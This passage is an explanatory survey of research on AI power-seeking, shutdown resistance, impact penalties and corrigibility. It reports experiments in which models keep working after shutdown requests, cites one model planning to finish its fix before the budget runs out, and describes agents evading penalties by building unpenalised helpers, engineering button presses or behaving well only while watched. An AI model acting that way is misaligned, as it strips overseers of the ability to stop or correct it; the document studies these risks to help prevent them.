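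An optimiser is retargetable, and so is a simple learner that tries each action many times and then sticks to the one that seemed best, but a program that always walks into the ghost is not. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. Their example is the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the 2015 learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which earned more reward. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli concluded that agents weren't yet dangerous because they couldn't learn complicated enough plans.

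The direction of the tendency depends on whether the settings assign values to moves or to outcomes. Suppose a player has five opening moves, and all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. Under most settings, an agent that assigns values to moves will choose a fatal one, while an agent that assigns values to outcomes will survive.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines whether the argument still holds after training, which rules out many reward functions. It considers only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, called the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

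In their model, the trained agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on into states it never visited in training. The rewards of unvisited states had no effect on training, so swapping them never removes a goal from the set. If a goal favours shutdown, the off state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the off state's reward with that of any such state produces a goal that favours staying on, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on, which is 90% if n is 9.

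Krakovna and Kramar had to assume that the agent learns a goal and that every goal in the set is equally likely. They also assumed finitely many states and actions, rewards that are never negative, and an agent that cares enough about the future. Finally, they assumed that no state from training is reachable from the new situation, which makes the agent's experience irrelevant to anything that can happen next.

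### What the count leaves out

Turner and colleagues anticipated the most obvious objection, that counting rearrangements weights them all equally, whereas designers try to specify a good reward function. They replied that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad thinks the count provides hardly any evidence about a particular agent. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and might value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 favour a crime. But this person isn't law-abiding by luck, because upbringing and experience don't shape values at random. Thorstad's second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who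 has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Neural networks likewise learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

This is a good reason to reject the figure of n/(n + 1), but it doesn't rule out the failure. The CoinRun agent also applied what it had learned to a new case, and it had learned the wrong thing.

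The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose the office replaces the robot's single off state with nine harmless ones, in each of which the robot sits in a cupboard and counts a different kind of sheep. Nine of the twelve final states are then harmless, so three reward functions in four favour the cupboard. Thorstad calls a set of states like this Dreamland. If most agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a capable agent would instead recognise that the nine states are much the same and value them alike, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

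Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. Turner estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless AI research changed course. The dissertation also proposes a remedy, an impact measure called attainable utility preservation. But an essay Turner wrote the same year, which Turner and Tadepalli cite as a caveat, gives a reason to doubt the formalism. It argues that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward, because rewards adjust the network during training but don't necessarily determine what it pursues elsewhere. If that is right, what holds for most reward functions need not hold for most of the goals that trained agents have.

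In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and finds that less follows from them than Bostrom thought. Suppose an agent assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out, and these values are independent and symmetric around the same average. Then, for any two acts with different prospects, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The office robot is as likely to prefer being off as mopping the kitchen forever. Staying on has an advantage only because it lets the robot choose among three final states later.

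Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave more choices for later. The second is towards acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble's expected value is an average of several random values, so it tends to be middling and is seldom the best of many options. The third is towards keeping one's present desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument for catastrophe gets weak support at best.

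In reply to Gallow and Thorstad, Tarsney defends what he calls a grain of truth in the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If position A offers every lottery that position B does and some more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose A. If A's range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly meets the first condition, because a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same result as a dead one.

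But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can settle all of them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because its chance of success there is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, because its chance there is 1/2 instead of 1/3. To predict the choice, you have to know which kind of agent is more common.

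Near-absolute power is different, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about an AI with a good chance of taking over than about one among many rivals of similar strength. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". But Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. A realistic estimate of the risk would need a well-justified probability distribution over the goals that training produces, and work on the theorems has stalled for lack of one.

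### Shutdown when catastrophe is at stake

Even an agent that tends to resist shutdown might not resist when the alternative is a catastrophe. Thorstad separates the general shutdown problem from the catastrophic shutdown problem, which is to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Only the second matters for existential safety. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with any of them has a reason to comply. Predicting resistance requires assuming that the agent cares nothing for human welfare and preferences, or that something else outweighs them. A shutdown request is also a warning that something is wrong, and Thorstad objects that a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley leaves such requests out.

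This reasoning requires an agent that recognises the danger and cares about it. Thorstad thinks language models give grounds for optimism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad proposed the same plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner's dissertation had already answered this kind of argument: an AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that training could hide this difference. An agent with bad goals would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour, and the rewards it earned would reinforce those goals. No theorem supports this forecast, but it means that a chatbot's good answers are weak evidence of what it would do with real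 power.

### Measured resistance to shutdown

Thorstad describes the most thorough of the early experiments, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and the model had to run a command to get each next problem. Partway through, the model was told that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

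An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers specified that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared when they explained that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the model it was being shut down because a more capable system was about to replace it.

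A newer evaluation, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tests shutdown in the middle of ordinary programming work. It uses 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line) and SWE-chat (conversations with real developers). Each of six shutdown requests was inserted at ten points in each record, and seven models were asked to continue, which made 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their authorised operator.

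With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran 300 tests per model on both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench with no way to verify the request. In a third experiment, they hid 32 fake requests per model in files and query results that the model read during its work, where the right response was to keep working. The table gives the percentage of genuine requests each model failed to obey and the number of fake ones it obeyed.

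| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Fake requests obeyed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
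| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Compliance also depended on how the request was worded. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain instructions to stop, compared with 6.1% of all requests. Without the signature check, the request models most often disobeyed was a warning that their token budget was nearly used up. With the check available, Kimi answered one such warning by planning to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

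In most failures to comply on the two benchmarks, the model issued the next command for the task instead of openly refusing. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, 22.0% put the task first and 23.9% gave no reason. Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every case, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine.

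These rates don't test the theorems directly, because they are shares of test runs, while the theorems concern shares of reward functions. But putting the task first is close to the cleaning robot's reason for cutting the wire. The evidence that more capable agents resist more is mixed. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, the three models that resisted most were also the most capable, but with a signature check, Qwen, a fairly small open-weight model, had the highest rate. The maths problems and programming tasks involved no catastrophe, so the results provide little evidence about the case that Thorstad considers decisive.

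## Impact measures: penalising side effects

Designers can't list everything that an AI should leave alone, but they could penalise it for changing things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on incomplete proxies supports this idea, because a robot that holds everything outside a well-chosen proxy constant makes only real gains. An impact measure penalises an agent for how far its action changes the world from a baseline, which is usually what would happen if the agent did nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the hope that an AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe would hold back because a catastrophe is a very large change, and that designers might find "change little" easier to specify than the full range of human values.

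Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one general form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b).

R_spec is the reward the designers specified, s is the present state and b is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The designers have to choose b, d and λ, and each choice has proved difficult.

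### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if nothing else changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed how it can fail otherwise in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using a gridworld sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating the dish permanently takes the world away from its starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

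The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent is penalised at every step for as long as the vase is whole, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing its own effects in this way to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

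*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing for that step, starting from the agent's current state. The rescue counts once, when it happens. After that, standing still matches the baseline exactly, so the agent leaves the vase alone. Comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects, since a vase just placed on a belt is still whole a moment later. The agent therefore uses a model of its environment to predict what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing, and compares this with what would follow if it did nothing at all.

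Sometimes, however, an agent ought to undo what it has done. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, the agent compares the house with one that it never left, in which the vase is whole, so it closes the door.

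So an agent with the inaction baseline closes the door but also puts the rescued vase back on the belt, while an agent with the stepwise baseline does neither. Opening the door was only a means to the shopping, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the task, and neither baseline accounts for this difference. Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the task's purpose, for example by rewarding the agent for every step that the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects, and that many tasks have no moment of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes the task also has a reason to avoid shutdown, like the cleaning robot.

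Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an AI is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a winding road to show a further problem with the stepwise baseline. At every moment, the default outcome is a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. "Follow the road" would be a better default than "do nothing", but it is specific to driving, and impact measures were meant to avoid the need for separate rules for every task.

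### The deviation

An obvious way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves, so it is near 1 if y is close and 0 if y is unreachable. The penalty 1 − R(s; b) reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty.

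Krakovna and colleagues replaced this penalty with relative reachability, which is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose that the only things that matter are two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four states, and that γ = 1. With both vases whole, the agent can still reach all four states. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, only one state is left, and the penalty is 3/4.

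Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the remedy in Turner's dissertation, considers goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most that the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i if it now takes action a, and Qᵢ(∅) the most it could earn if it now does nothing. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

The vertical bars mean that AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Nobody minds if an agent gets better at serving the right goal, but Turner and colleagues use a shutdown example to explain why AUP penalises gains too. Suppose someone is about to switch off the office robot. If it does nothing, two auxiliary goals are worth only 0.4 and 0.6 to it, but by hiding it could raise them to 4 and 6. A penalty that covers only losses would be zero, while AUP's penalty is (3.6 + 5.4)/1, or 9. A later design for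 a corrigible agent includes AUP as a component.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive a measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. At each step, they suppose that the agent's current task has ended and that its new task is to reach a randomly chosen state. The agent earns an auxiliary reward proportional to the average of γᴺ over these future tasks, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task. Breaking a vase lowers this reward because it rules out every future task that requires the vase to be intact. However, the agent could also raise the reward by stopping the customer from eating the sushi. To prevent this, they add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start and would need N′ steps to complete the same future task. The real agent's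 credit for that task is then γ to the power of N or N′, whichever is larger.

Krakovna and colleagues say an interference incentive exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment. This follows because the larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so the agent's credit for a task is at most γ to the power of N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy earns exactly that on every task, so no policy can earn more.

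The proof doesn't hold when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person comes into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. The right baseline therefore depends on whether the person would have knocked over the vase this time, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how an agent could work that out except in a simulator.

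### The weight of the penalty

Suppose the office robot has to carry a parcel across the room, and its two auxiliary goals are keeping flowers in a vase and sorting the post. If it does nothing, these goals are worth 4 and 6 to it. A shortcut earns a task reward of 1 but breaks the vase, which leaves the goals worth 1 and 6. A detour earns 0.9 and takes the robot slightly further from the post, which leaves them worth 4 and 5.5. The AUP penalty divides the changes by the baseline total of 10.

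| Option | Task reward | Change in auxiliary values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 3 + 0 | 1 − 0.3λ |
| Detour | 0.9 | 0 + 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.05λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The detour beats the shortcut when λ exceeds 0.4, and doing nothing beats the detour when λ exceeds 18. Between those values, the robot delivers the parcel and spares the vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful.

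Lindner and colleagues warn that this procedure can fail because the useful range of λ may be narrow. If the detour changed the two auxiliary values by 2.6 in total instead of 0.5, the robot would take it only if λ were between 2.5 and about 3.5. A designer who lowered λ from 4 to 2 in one step would see the robot go from doing nothing to breaking the vase. If the detour changed the values by more than 2.7, no λ would make the robot take it. The range is narrow when the task requires nearly as much change as the side effect causes, which is likely for ambitious tasks.

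### Gridworlds and larger tests

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds. Each gridworld tests one behaviour the agent should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
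|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, no planning model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
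| AUP, stepwise baseline, full version | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Most of the failures come from the baseline or from ignoring gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. They also found that five random auxiliary goals were enough, and concluded that an agent's prospects on different goals are correlated. If they were unrelated, a designer would need a vast number of random goals to protect the one that matters.

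The future-tasks agent of Krakovna and colleagues left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the small gridworlds. It also caused none in a box-pushing puzzle with two boxes, while an agent that tried only to keep its starting state reachable caused two per episode. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the calculation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty.

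*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which didn't affect its score. The single auxiliary goal was the output of a small network that compresses the agent's view of the game into one number.

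In the four tasks, AUP's side effects were 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those caused by the same learning algorithm without a penalty. AUP earned more reward than the unpenalised agent in the first two tasks, less in the third and about the same in the fourth. Turner and colleagues speculate that the penalty may have helped the agent learn. An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks but earned less reward. In the one task where new cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned no reward.

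These are good results for a method that is given no information about green cells. They are still far from existential safety, because reducing side effects by a quarter or even by 72% is useful only if the remaining ones are tolerable. SafeLife also counts every disturbance of the green cells as harm, so it can't test whether an agent distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

### Chaos and values

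Small actions can have enormous consequences. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which slightly alters the weather and may delay somebody's conception by seconds, changing who is born. If the agent measures impact by comparing the actual future with the baseline future, every action has a huge impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that a high penalty weight λ then makes the agent do nothing, while a low one lets it cause real harm, since the penalty doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of the consequences of any action.

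One proposed remedy is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Lifting a finger changes which storms occur but, as far as anyone can predict, not how likely storms are. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein argued for this in 2017, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that implemented it.

The penalty must also reflect which effects are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising λ doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or still risks releasing the toxic waste. Naiff and Goel describe a more extreme case, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion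 years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone is a trivial effect compared with that shift.

AUP avoids the orbit problem if its auxiliary goals involve things that people care about, since few of those depend on the orbits of distant planets. But then somebody has to choose the goals. Random goals worked well in Turner and colleagues' experiments, but a gridworld contains only the few objects that its designer thought worth including, such as a crate, a vase and a person, so a random goal there is about something that matters. Most random goals in the physical world would concern arrangements of atoms that nobody cares about.

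### Agents that build a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. The office robot could build a second robot with the same task but no penalty and no obligation to obey the first. The second robot could then collect keys, tools and electricity without limit, and the first would be no more powerful by AUP's definition.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines how an agent might escape its penalty by building a helper. According to Naiff and Goel's summary, this can get round a penalty for gaining abilities, but not one for losing them. The agent must not control the helper, because the helper's powers would then count as the agent's own, and the penalty for building the helper must not be too large. Naiff and Goel consider these conditions easy to meet.

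The stepwise baseline makes the evasion easier. Once the helper is running, it keeps going whether or not the first robot does anything. The first robot can therefore stand still, which matches its baseline exactly, and receive no further penalty while the helper changes the world. If the penalty included the predicted effects of building the helper, the first robot would be penalised when it did so, but only once, and only for the effects on its own abilities.

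In the off-switch gridworld above, only agents with a penalty on gains left the switch alone, and a helper can defeat that kind of penalty. An earlier proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein avoids this problem by measuring the world instead of the agent. It would track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compare them with their expected values if nobody had ever switched the AI on. A helper's effects would show up in such a list. But the list has to include whatever matters and exclude whatever varies harmlessly, so its designers again have to say which effects are important.

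### Side effects as delayed specification

By 2022, researchers had several penalties that worked in gridworlds but no agreed statement of the problem that the penalties were supposed to solve. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proposed one. Their agent doesn't know the true reward function, only how probable each candidate is. At every step, there is a probability p that a person reveals the true reward function, and from then on the agent pursues it optimally. They proved that, until then, the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

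(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. E and V* mean the same as in the power-seeking theorems, with the average taken over the candidate reward functions. The first part is what the agent can expect to earn now. The second, which is close to those theorems' measure of power, is its ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. An agent that expects an answer soon should therefore keep its options open.

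Turner and colleagues also rewrote this reward in the form of an impact measure, as the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the drop in average attainable value compared with a baseline. The weight p/(1 − p) takes the place of λ, so λ can be read as the odds that a correction arrives at the next step. It is about 0.11 if p is 10% and 1 if p is 50%.

The formula doesn't match AUP exactly. Its baseline term doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so every baseline leads to the same best policy, and the theorem can't be used to settle the dispute over the vase and the door. The formula also rewards gains, whereas AUP penalises them, so an agent that follows the formula has a reason to increase its own power. This does no harm in the model, because the agent can't affect when the person reveals the true goal. A real agent might be able to prevent the correction, and Turner and colleagues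 acknowledge that seeking power may then be a bad idea.

They tested AUP against this standard with 1,000 random candidates for the true goal, revealing the goal after ten steps. AUP did better than an agent with no penalty for 78% of the goals in the gridworld with the crate, but for only 49% in the one with the pacing person, and they couldn't explain the difference. They had not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the new problem, and they wrote that choosing a baseline "remains more of an art than a science". Even with a perfect definition of low impact, they wrote, someone would still have to work out how to train an AI to care about it, which they thought was most of the work.

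### Tuning λ during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models. It uses any set of scores, such as ratings by smaller models, in place of the reward an agent could obtain on auxiliary goals. Let qᵢ(a) be the score that overseer i gives to action a, and let a₀ be a cautious default action. The penalty is Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|, and the system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. The overseers don't have to agree on what is best, as long as their scores change when an action departs from the default.

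They also stopped asking designers to guess λ. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates λ by the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α),

where α is the loss rate that the user is willing to accept and η is a step size. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which is a loss rate of exactly one in twenty. The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a way to control the error rate of a decision rule without assumptions about how the data arise.

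Let λ₀ be the starting value, and let λ̄ be a value high enough that the system always takes the default action. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over the first T actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

Each update adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, so the total loss in excess of the target equals the rise in λ divided by η. λ can't rise much above λ̄, because the system takes only default actions, which cause no loss, whenever λ is at or above λ̄. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and the other numbers are as before, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 5.11% after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen.

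The proof assumes that the default action never causes loss, so it does not address the old problem of unsafe inaction. It also assumes that at least one overseer's score changes whenever the system departs from the default, and that somebody recognises harm when it happens. Overman and Bayati show that a weaker bound still holds if reports of harm are late or noisy.

The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the default was the action with the fewest violations. The table shows the results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

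| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a second test, on real software problems, the rate of bad outcomes was 5.0%, against a target of 5%. The penalty reduced performance more than in the first test. The system solved 14.3% of the problems with the penalty, 29.0% without it, and 12.0% if it always took the default action.

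This is the first guarantee in this line of research that applies to a deployed language model without requiring it to be an optimal agent. However, it limits only the average loss, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Each loss is capped at 1, so over a million actions, human extinction would add at most 0.000001 to the average. A system with a target of 5% could cause extinction and stay well within the bound. The update rule also responds to a harmful action only after the system has taken it, and a long run of harmless actions makes the system less cautious.

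If the target were zero, λ would never fall, and the theorem would limit the total loss instead of the average. With the numbers above, the limit is 11 full losses. A larger step size lowers the limit towards one, but no step size rules out the first loss unless λ starts so high that the system does only the default.

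## Indifference to shutdown

No penalty on side effects rules out a first serious mistake, so people also need to be able to stop an agent that has made one. Nate Soares and three colleagues, one of them Stuart Armstrong, turned this into a research problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. By Thorstad's summary, they wanted an agent that not only tolerates correction but also avoids manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. They then studied a simplified version with a single shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates its five requirements:

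- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A robot that never moves meets every requirement except the last, so the difficulty lies in combining obedience with useful work.

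### A correction that cancels the button

Armstrong had proposed a method called utility indifference in 2010. Suppose the office robot expects its work to be worth 100 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 30%. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 70. Jamming it reduces the value of the work by 1 but guarantees the remaining 99, so the robot jams it. The designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but with a reward of 150 it would try to get somebody to press the button. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the right figure changes with what the robot does beforehand.

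Armstrong's solution is to calculate the figure afresh for each action. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work and U_S the one for shutting down. If somebody presses the button after the robot has taken action a, the robot receives U_S plus a correction:

θ(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

In the example, θ is 100 − 0 = 100. If p is the chance of a press after action a, the total value of a is

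(1 − p) × E[U_N | no press, a] + p × (E[U_S | press, a] + θ(a)) = E[U_N | no press, a].

The chance that somebody presses the button no longer affects the robot's expected utility. Leaving the button alone is now worth 100, while jamming it or spending 1 unit of work to persuade somebody to press it is worth 99. After somebody presses the button, the correction is fixed, so the robot chooses its next action by U_S alone and shuts down.

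### What an indifferent agent neglects

The same equation explains the failures that Soares and colleagues found. The robot acts as though nobody will press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's cable frays and mending it would mean doing 1 unit less work, the robot leaves it frayed. If using the copper in the cable would raise the value of the robot's work from 100 to 101, the robot pulls the cable out.

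The robot also has no reason to build obedient successors. Suppose it can build a helper that has no shutdown button and raises the value of the robot's work to 101. Adding a penalty to U_S doesn't discourage this. If U_S subtracts 50 when a helper is still running after shutdown, the correction grows from 101 to 151 and cancels the penalty exactly. The robot's choices before a shutdown don't take into account how badly the shutdown would go.

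The correction can also give the robot an incentive to have the button pressed on bad days. Suppose the robot's work is worth 180 on a good day and 20 on a bad day, and the two are equally likely. If the robot can arrange for somebody to press the button only on bad days, the average value of days without a press rises from 100 to 180. The correction raises the value of days with a press to 180 too, so the robot's expected utility rises by 80 even though it does no more work. Decision theorists call this managing the news. Avoiding it requires a correction that treats the press as unrelated to whether the day is good or bad.

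Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. Koen Holtman later tried to repair some of the weaknesses. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* adds a safety layer, including a correction like Armstrong's, to an agent that can reason about changes to its own utility function. Holtman proved that the layer removes the agent's reason to resist changes by authorised people and gives the agent a reason to protect key parts of the layer. The proof covers "non-hostile" universes, where nothing is strong enough to break the layer. In a later design, counterfactual planning, the agent learns about the real world but chooses its actions in an imaginary one where the button has no effect. The designers therefore have to identify the button in the agent's world model, but the parts of a trained neural network aren't labelled.

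### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, whose prediction Leike and colleagues tested in the off-switch gridworld, asked a narrower question in 2016 about whether interruptions distort what an agent learns by trial and error. In their model, a person sometimes overrides the agent's choice of action. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if it still arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted.

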